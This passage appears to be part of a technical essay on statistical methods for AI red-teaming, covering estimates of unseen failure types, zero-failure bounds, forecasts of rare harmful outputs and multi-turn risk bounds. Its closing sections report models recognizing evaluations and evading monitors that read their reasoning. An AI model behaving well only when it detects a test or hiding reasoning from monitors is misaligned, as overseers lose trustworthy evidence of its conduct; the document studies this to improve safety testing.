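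Disproving smoothness takes much less work. If two prompts are 0.01 apart and repeated runs give failure rates of 0 and 60 percent, L is at least 60 under that distance measure. Every possible prompt would then need a test less than 0.01 away to keep the limit on the failure rate below 60 percent.

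## Estimating how many failure types are still unseen

Similar prompts can get very different responses, so a team can't rule out a severe failure on one prompt just because similar prompts got safe responses. In 1992, the computer scientist John Rushby raised the same problem about ordinary software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behavior changes gradually, but software's behavior can change abruptly from one input to the next, so Rushby saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that some statistical methods don't need gradual change because they use only how often each kind of behavior has appeared so far.

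### Testing as the discovery of species

Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rainforest, so they identify the species in a sample and estimate how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating software testing the same way. Each test is like an insect, and the behavior it produces is like the insect's species. That behavior could be the path an input takes through a program or, for a red team, a failure type. Nobody knows the total number of types, so the tester estimates it.

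The estimate relies on the rare types. A type that has turned up 20 times was almost certain to be found, so it provides little information about what is missing. If many types have turned up only once, the tests have probably missed others that are about as rare.

Suppose a red team draws 1,000 prompts at random from a very large collection and runs each one once. A judge flags 60 responses as unsafe, and the team sorts them into 14 failure types. Five types appear once and three appear twice. The other six account for the remaining 49 failures.

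### The chance that the next test finds a new type

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out how to estimate this chance, called the discovery probability, while breaking the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

The idea is to treat each of the 1,000 prompts in turn as if it had come last. A prompt would then have revealed a new type only if none of the other 999 produced that type. This is true of five prompts, the ones behind the five types that appear once. The estimate is therefore 5/1,000, or 0.005. In general, with f₁ as the number of types that appear exactly once and n as the number of tests:

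discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n

The algebra gives nearly the same result. If each test reveals a certain type with probability p, the chance that n tests miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The type's average contribution to f₁/n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical when p is small. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) shows that the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average, and that it also works when only some outcomes are of interest, such as the rare faults that could bring down a power grid. The red team therefore doesn't have to sort its 940 harmless responses into types, though it must include them in n.

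At 0.005, the team can expect to run about 200 more prompts before it finds a new type. The estimate is rough, because it depends on only five failures. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive an approximate formula for the average squared error, where f₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice:

(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

The observed counts give a typical error of about 0.003 after we take the square root, so the true probability could easily be 0.002 or 0.008.

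Even a rough estimate can be better than a tester's impression of progress. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a library that reads image files. Between hours 12 and 24, the estimated probability of finding a new path fell about ninefold, because the number of paths that had appeared only once dropped from 447 to 95 while the number of tests nearly doubled. But the time since the last new path had dropped from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, so a tester watching only that might have thought discoveries were speeding up.

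### How many types remain

A second formula, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced, estimates how many types are missing. Suppose that all failure types are equally common and that each appears λ times on average in 1,000 prompts. If they appear at random, the number of types that appear once should be about λ times the number that never appear. Twice the number that appear twice should also be about λ times the number that appear once. In the example, the second relationship gives λ = (2 × 3)/5 = 1.2, and the first then gives 5/1.2, or about 4 unseen types. Combining the two steps gives the Chao1 formula:

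unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula gives a lower bound on the number of unseen types. Real failure types are not equally common, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing, so the true number is usually higher. Adding four unseen types to the 14 the team found gives a total of about 18, so the team has found at most about 77 percent of all the types.

The bound holds on average, and a single result can change it considerably. If one of the three types that appeared twice had appeared a third time, the estimate would rise from 4 to 6. When no type appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero, so Böhme uses f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 instead, which would give 10 for the same f₁.

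The same data can't provide an upper bound on the number of unseen types. Suppose the model also had 1,000 other failure types, each triggered by a random prompt once in ten million tries. Together they would add only 0.0001 to the discovery probability, and the team would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one of them in 1,000 prompts. The team can therefore estimate the chance of finding a new type reasonably well and still be wrong about the number of unseen types by a factor of hundreds.

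The estimated total for Böhme's image library changed substantially during testing. AFL had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, and the formula put the total at about 6,370. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 150 more paths, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, and AFL's modified display showed 97.9 percent coverage. By the end of a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and discoveries had almost stopped. The first estimate was therefore probably about 1,000 too high, and the second was almost 200 too low. Measured against the paths found by the end of the week, coverage after 24 hours was no more than about 95 percent.

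### Regrouping the same failures

Both formulas depend on how the team groups its failures. Suppose a colleague sorts the same 60 failures more finely, into 40 types, of which 30 appear once and 5 appear twice.

| | 14 broad types | 40 narrow types |
|---|---|---|
| Types that appear once | 5 | 30 |
| Types that appear twice | 3 | 5 |
| Discovery probability | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Average number of prompts until the next new type | 200 | 33 |
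| Unseen types, at least | 4 | 90 |
| Share of types found, at most | 77% | 31% |
| New types expected in another 1,000 prompts | 3 | 26 |

(The last row uses a formula from Böhme that allows for new types becoming harder to find as testing continues.)

Both columns describe the same failures in the same model, and neither is wrong. The broad types might be the harmful actions an assistant took, and the narrow types might be combinations of action and pretext. A team can have seen most of the harmful actions but few of the ways to provoke them.

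Splitting types more finely never lowers the estimated discovery probability, because a type that appears once can't be split. If every failure counts as its own type, f₁ is 60 and the discovery probability is 0.06, which is the attack success rate. If all 60 failures count as one type, it is zero. A team could therefore report any result between zero and its attack success rate by choosing how to group its failures. Shelar and Desell's clustering settings sorted the same prompts into anywhere from 1 to 488 groups, so a team would have wide freedom in that choice. To prevent this, the team should choose its grouping rule before it counts and publish the rule with the estimate.

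### Overlap between two teams

Another way to estimate the total is to compare the findings of two teams. Ecologists use the same method to estimate a fish population. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 30 failure types, another finds 25, and 15 types are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's types. If the teams worked independently and all types were equally easy to find, the second team should also have found about half of all the types there are. Its 25 types would then be half of the total, which makes the total 50:

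total ≈ (30 × 25) / 15 = 50

The two teams together found 40 different types, so about 10 remain unseen. This method doesn't require counts of how often each type appeared, which helps when testers repeat their successful attacks.

The estimate is too low when both teams tend to find the same types. Suppose the model has 100 failure types, of which 40 are easy to find with familiar methods and 60 are hard. The table shows what the teams would find on average.

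| | Easy types (40) | Hard types (60) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Second team | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Both teams | 14.85 | 0.15 | 15 |

The teams get exactly the same counts as before, so they would still estimate 50 types when there are 100. This happens even if neither team copies the other, because the same types are easy for both to find. Shared habits make the problem worse, since two teams that have read the same papers, start from the same public prompts or use the same attacking model will find many of the same types and miss many of the same ones.

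The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on fraud and the other on weapons, they might have only 5 types in common, and the formula would give 150. The estimate can also be inflated if the teams describe the same failure differently and don't notice the match. Iyer and colleagues' audit, which found one attack under 29 names, suggests that such missed matches are a real risk. The teams should therefore agree on a grouping rule but choose their methods separately.

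### What the estimates assume

The Good-Turing and Chao1 formulas assume that tests are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, such as a log of real requests or a program that writes prompts. An estimate applies only to that source. If the program writes only in English, the estimate doesn't cover failures that occur only in other languages.

Running the same prompt several times breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a team runs 100 prompts ten times each, and one prompt fails in eight of its ten runs. That failure type looks common because it appears eight times, even if no other prompt produced it. The estimated discovery probability will be too low. The team can avoid this by counting how many prompts, rather than runs, produced each type. Near-copies of a prompt cause the same problem and are harder to spot.

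An agent's actions in one test, such as saving a note or deleting a file, can also affect the next. Böhme recommends restoring the same starting state before every test. Random variation in a model's responses is less of a problem, because the team can treat a prompt and one random response as a single draw.

An agent can also fail in several ways at once. If a single run deletes files, discloses private data and sends money, and none of these failures appears in any other run, f₁ rises by three although only one run revealed anything new. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an extreme case in software, where one test reaches a long stretch of new code. In their invented example, the number of units seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021 on the hundredth test, so f₁/n is 10.21, which is too large for a probability. They instead count the tests that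 contain at least one such unit, and the three such tests give an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, their estimate had a fifth of the median error of the usual one.

The formulas also need a reliable judge, because they depend on the rarest failures, so a few mistakes can change the result. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 940 harmless responses in the first example, or about five, and each looks unlike any other failure. The number of types that appear once doubles to 10, the discovery probability doubles to 0.01, and the estimated number of unseen types rises from 4 to 17. Only 16 flagged responses would then belong to types that appeared once or twice, so somebody could check them all by hand.

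Failures that the judge misses are harder to deal with. If the judge never detects a certain type of failure, that type will not appear in the counts, however often it occurs. Böhme notes that the statistical guarantees in software testing cover only faults that the checking tool can detect.

### When the search adapts

Red teams rarely draw their prompts from a fixed source. When testers find a failure, they usually try variations of it. If the team in the first example had tried ten variations of each of its five one-time failures, and most had produced the same type of failure as the original, no type would have appeared only once. The estimated discovery probability would have fallen to zero, even though the team had learned nothing about the types it hadn't found.

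Coverage-guided fuzzers adapt too, because they build on the inputs they have saved. This can make a bug easier to find as the search goes on. For instance, a fuzzer that has saved a file with three of the four correct opening bytes is far more likely to get past an image program's check than it was at the start. An estimate based on the whole search gives too much weight to the early period, when the bug was harder to find. Researchers call this adaptive bias.

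Böhme was at first optimistic that the bias would be small. In his 2018 experiments, he ran AFL, which adapts, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and reported that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more tests. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for a fixed source systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

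They also proposed two kinds of correction. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) reports that the best of these, a version of the Good-Turing estimate called the mean local estimator, almost never underestimated the true discovery probability. Overestimates are safer because they lead a team to test for too long rather than stop too soon. Liyanage also reports that, under realistic assumptions, the bias shrinks as a fuzzer keeps running.

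*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that predicts how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code. The method relies on a fuzzer's behavior changing little over a short stretch of the search. It takes many such stretches and shuffles the order of the tests within each, which removes the trend within the stretch while keeping the same tests. It then estimates the rate of discovery in each shuffled stretch and extrapolates the trend across stretches. On four of five programs, its predictions had at most a tenth of the bias of those from a standard method that does not account for the fuzzer's adaptation.

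These corrections may not work as well for red teams. A fuzzer follows the same rules throughout and changes mainly through the inputs it saves, but a human tester can read about a new jailbreak and change strategy completely, so earlier results can't be used to predict later ones. A simpler solution is to let the team spend part of the budget following up on failures however it likes, and spend the rest on random prompts from a fixed source. The estimate should use only the results from the random prompts.

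A team can also adapt by choosing among several fixed sources. Bubeck and colleagues designed a method for this, called Good-UCB. For each source i, it calculates

f₁ᵢ / nᵢ + c × √(ln t / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of tests from source i, t is the total number of tests, and f₁ᵢ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once across all sources, with that one appearance in source i. The next test comes from the source with the highest result. The first term is larger for sources that are still producing new types, and the second is larger for sources that the team has hardly tried. c sets the weight of the second term.

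Suppose a team has three prompt generators. The first has produced 600 prompts, with two failure types that appeared only once. The second has produced 300 prompts, with three such types, and the third has produced 100 prompts, with none. With c at 0.02, the results are about 0.005, 0.013 and 0.005, so the team should use the second generator next. With c at 0.1, the third generator has a slightly higher result than the second because the team has tried it so little. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible rate of discovery in large problems, but their proof assumes that the sources share no items of interest and that each draws evenly from the same number of items. In their simulations, the method also worked well when these conditions did not hold.

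### The rising cost of new types

New types usually become harder to find as testing continues, because the common ones turn up first. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the effort needed to find new ones rises, using more than four years of computing time on almost 300 programs. They used records of earlier fuzzing runs to calculate what would have happened if the fuzzer had run 2, 4, 8 or more times as fast, to simulate adding machines.

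Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor, so the number needed grew exponentially. Across 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this pattern explained more than 97 percent of the variation in the number of additional bugs found. The calculation ignores the effort of coordinating many machines, so the resources actually needed would be greater.

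Suppose a red team sees such a pattern, with the number of types that have appeared once staying at five as old ones appear again and new ones replace them. By the Good-Turing formula, the discovery probability after n prompts is then 5/n, so each doubling of the number of prompts adds about 5 × ln 2, or 3.5, new types. The team would have 14 types after 1,000 prompts, about 21 after 4,000 and about 49 after a million. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of at least 18 types in total, but treating that lower bound as the likely total would be misleading.

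A red team that invents new methods might do better than this, since Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers that kept the same strategy. The pattern still gives a team reason to be careful when discoveries slow down, because a week without a new type may mean only that the next one would take two weeks to find.

There may be no meaningful total number of failure types to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities in modern software is essentially unlimited. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Spring concludes that organizations should put more effort into distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks than into trying to find every flaw.

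Under the theorem, a particular program could still have a finite number of vulnerabilities, even if nobody has a reliable way to list them all. A red team can also make the number of failure types finite by grouping failures broadly. But Spring also points out that whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on an organization's security policy, and policies change. Likewise, if a developer decides that a language model must no longer give a certain kind of advice, the number of failure types can rise without any change to the model.

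### New types and severe types

The discovery probability counts every new type equally. At a value of 0.005, the next new type could be another way to make the model swear or a way to make it help with a weapon. A falling discovery probability doesn't mean that the remaining failures are mild. Developers usually work hardest to prevent the most severe failures, so these may be among the rarest.

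The formula also works when only some outcomes are of interest, so a team can estimate the chance of finding a new severe type by counting only severe types. If one of the five types that appeared once in the first example was severe, the estimate is 1/1,000. Its typical error is also about 1/1,000, because it depends on a single failure. If none of the five was severe, the estimate is zero, but the true chance may not be.

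Estimating how bad an unseen failure could be requires a different branch of statistics, extreme value theory, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how much larger an unseen value might be. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* applies it to Java libraries that can leak secrets through side effects such as how long a calculation takes. The fuzzer looks for the largest difference between runs of the same program, and the theory estimates how much larger that difference could get with more testing. Unlike a measured difference in running time, a red team's severity score is usually a judge's opinion on a scale with a fixed maximum. Once several failures have reached that maximum, the scores can't show how much worse the next one could be.

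## How much a test without failures shows

If a red team runs 1,000 tests and finds no failures, the formulas for unseen failure types give an estimated discovery probability of zero, because no type has appeared. The true chance of a failure may be higher, and a developer about to release a model to millions of people needs to know how high it could be.

To find out how much a test without failures shows, testers can set aside regions and types and ask how often the model fails on inputs from a stated source, such as a random sample of real conversations. The tests then cover a range of failure rates that their results make implausible.

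### The rule of three

If each conversation independently leads to a failure with probability p, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, a test of 1,000 conversations would finish without a failure only about once in 23,000 repeats, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If p were 0.1 percent, the same test would finish without a failure 37 percent of the time, so a clean result can't rule that rate out.

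The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a model goes through n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3 percent, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

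The 95 percent confidence level describes the method. If the true rate is above 0.3 percent, the team had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. The chance that the rate is below 0.3 percent also depends on how likely a high rate was before the test, so it may not be 95 percent.

With n = 1,000 tests, a single failure raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.3 percent to about 4.7/n, or 0.47 percent. A poor judge can raise the bound more. If the judge detects no failures but misses half of those that occur, the bound on the true rate doubles to 0.6 percent, because the tests limit only the rate of failures the judge detects.

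OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. Even ten runs without a failure would be good evidence of improvement, because a model with a 48 percent failure rate would get through ten runs only about once in 700 attempts. But ten such runs would also be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, so a result of 0 percent means little without the number of runs.

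### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a risky model that fails at rate p₁ and an acceptable one that fails at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the risky model divided by the chance of one from the acceptable model:

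Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The developer multiplies the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero makes it much less likely that the model is risky.

Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, and the failure rate per prompt is 0.001 for a risky model and 0.0005 for an acceptable one. The risky model would have no failures 59 percent of the time and the acceptable model 77 percent of the time, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. A developer who first thought the model equally likely to be risky or acceptable would lower the probability that it is risky from 50 to 44 percent. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the same result would lower it to 7 percent.

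The formula also gives the number of prompts that a team needs. If r is p₀/p₁ and the team wants a ratio of at most τ, then

n ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ × (1 − r))

Kaur gives these figures for an acceptable rate that is half the risky one:

| Risky rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
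| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs the last column.

Kaur assumes that a team could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if the risky rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The eight public test suites that Kaur examined contain 250 to 2,100 prompts, enough for harms that occur about once in 100 prompts but far too few for harms that occur once in 10,000.

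The boundary depends on how many tests a developer can run. A developer who could automate ten million independent tests would move it to 1.4 in ten million. Halving the odds is also a low standard. With 100,000 prompts, a test without failures divides the odds by 100 only if the risky rate is above about 9 in 100,000.

Kaur also finds that above a certain rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a risky rate of 1 percent, it is 1.4 times as strong. At that rate, as Kaur notes, a single failure also favors the acceptable model, because the risky model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable one between two and three times. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a failure that somebody has found. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the behavior, and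 no number of clean results can disprove that.

### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's responses. The failure rates in the formula are then the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against a risky model and against an acceptable one. In the examples below, which build on Kaur's invented figures, the campaign fails.

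| Chance of success against a risky model | Against an acceptable model | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divided by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divided by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | None |

All three attacks have the same success rate against a risky model. An attack that works on nearly every model, perhaps because the judge counts mild rudeness as a success, gives little information when it fails. One failed campaign with the attack in the top row gives as much information as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. This is a strong reason to improve attacks instead of adding prompts.

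A team has to measure the attack's chance of success against both a risky model and an acceptable one before it can use those figures. It could run the attack on a model it knows is risky, and Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring the chance against an acceptable model is harder, because somebody first has to establish that a model is acceptable. The team also has to count campaigns rather than prompts, so an expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one test.

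### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The rule of three uses only whether each response was a failure. But if a model refuses two prompts once each, it might still comply with one of them on one try in 1,000 and never comply with the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that haven't yet happened.

They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. Millions of prompts will usually include some that are more dangerous than any in a sample of 1,000. To forecast how much more dangerous, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

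ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends it beyond them. The worst of n prompts should have roughly the score that one in n of all prompts exceeds.

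In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10⁴ tries and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast shrinks it by a quarter again at each step:

| Prompts | Exponent | Worst prompt works about once in |
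|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 10,000 tries |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 tries |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 178 tries |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 49 tries |

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for two versions of Claude and their base models. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any responses.

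The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts from the ten highest scores came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If the 1.7 average covers these same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

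The direction of the errors matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method underestimated the worst prompt 34 percent of the time, while the simpler method did so 72 percent of the time.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword indicating useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. Such a prediction is closer to what a developer wants to know, and the result suggests that the method is useful as a warning, but it is wrong too often to serve as a guarantee.

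They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' elicitation probabilities. The risk of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts each cause a failure once in 100,000 tries on average, running each prompt once gives a 63 percent chance of at least one failure.

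Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the sample. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation. But a billion prompts is a million times more than a sample of 1,000, and the ten highest scores can't show whether the line stays straight that far. The forecasts also assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the sample.

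### The risk of a single prompt

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many responses when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a test can miss when it takes only one response to each request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took one response with no randomness, then sampled 10,000 responses.

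| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably includes some false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response for 63 percent of requests even if the model never failed. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the same judge scored every model and the results differed greatly between models.

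Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations away from refusal, sample responses from that version, and correct for the change. Each harmful response x counts as

(probability of x from the original model) / (probability of x from the unsafe version)

and the estimate is the total of these values divided by the number of samples. Suppose one harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 5 from the unsafe version. With 500 samples, the original would produce it 0.05 times on average, so a tester would probably see nothing. The unsafe version would produce it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and 100 × 0.0005 / 500 gives the correct answer of 0.0001.

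The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It usually underestimates the probability of a harmful response that the unsafe version rarely gives, because most samples miss it. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the unsafe version with the original model. They also report some probabilities far too small to check by brute force with 10,000 samples, including one of 5 in a trillion. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

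Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much wording matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewrites more effective. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of responding harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance with the most dangerous rewrite. The risk of one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of a request, and a test suite with one wording per request could easily show no failures by luck.

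Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 99.9 percent of prompts have a risk of at most 10 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts has a higher risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They split the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30 percent to make the predictions and 70 percent to check them, so nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests than for new kinds of request.

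### Bounds for whole conversations

People can also lead a model toward a harmful answer over several turns, which single-prompt tests don't cover. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* (ICLR, 2026) describes C3LLM, a framework that treats a whole conversation as one test.

The framework starts from a graph in which each point is a prompt and lines connect prompts with related meanings. A conversation is a sequence of points, and the rule for choosing the sequence represents the attacker's ability. The weakest attacker picks each prompt independently. A stronger one follows the lines. The strongest also chooses each prompt based on the conversation so far and the distance to a harmful goal.

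The tester samples conversations under one of these rules, and a judge model decides which became catastrophic. The Clopper-Pearson method gives lower and upper bounds on the failure probability by finding the rates at which the observed count would be surprisingly high or low. For example, if 40 of 50 sampled conversations failed, the 95 percent bounds would be about 66 and 90 percent. When no conversations fail, the rule of three approximates the upper bound.

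Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had lower risks than the other models, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had higher ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound in one cybercrime setting was above 70 percent. This bound applies only to conversations that the sampling rule would produce from that graph, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of real conversations about cybercrime end badly. A real attacker can also use prompts that the graph doesn't contain. A bound is still more useful than a bare success rate because readers can see how much of the result might be luck.

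### Prompts that are not independent

Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. These near-copies distort the rule of three, just as they distort estimates of unseen types. If 1,000 prompts always succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one prompt.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of tests is roughly

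n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 520 prompts in groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 520/3.4, or about 153. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent. Kaur warns that using the effective number is only approximate and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly.

Sampling several responses per prompt raises the same problem. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur cites, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt is about 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, so the 4 prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 such responses. The rate per response, which matters more to users, could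 be from 0.24 to 1.2 percent before accounting for sampling error.

### Tests and attackers

Like an estimate of unseen types, a test result without failures applies only to the source of the test prompts, which may differ from real use. Kaur compared HarmBench and another collection of harmful requests, AdvBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real messages. This is expected because the benchmarks imitate attackers, who are a minority of users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how accurate the imitation is.

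*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that testers have to define the quantity it estimates. The definition states what the rate applies to by specifying three things: what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and what information and resources they have. A precise definition can still be useless for assessing safety. For example, a team could define unsafe behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

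Even a good definition of attackers' behavior can go out of date quickly. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people may copy it, so a prompt absent from last month's conversations can be common in this month's. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model but leave the effect on their forecasts to later research. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating the estimate on recent traffic, but the estimate will always lag a little behind what attackers are doing.

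### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared to recognize that it was in a test (evaluation awareness) more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It performed about the same on most alignment tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

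Mowshowitz argues that equal scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't show whether he is right. The new model may behave as well as the old one in real use, or it may behave worse but score the same because it recognizes more tests and behaves better during them. A model can also recognize a test without changing its behavior.

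A model may recognize a test without saying so in its output, so counting visible signs of recognition doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it is given, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

The effect on the rule of three can be large. Suppose a model recognizes a share w of the tests and always behaves safely in those. Only the other n(1 − w) tests provide information about its behavior in real use, so the upper bound becomes

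3 / (n × (1 − w))

If the model recognizes 90 percent of 1,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 to 3 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the tests give no useful bound, however many the team runs. Kaur points out that if a model decides once that it is under test and applies the same strategy throughout, its 1,000 safe responses are not independent, because they all reflect that one decision.

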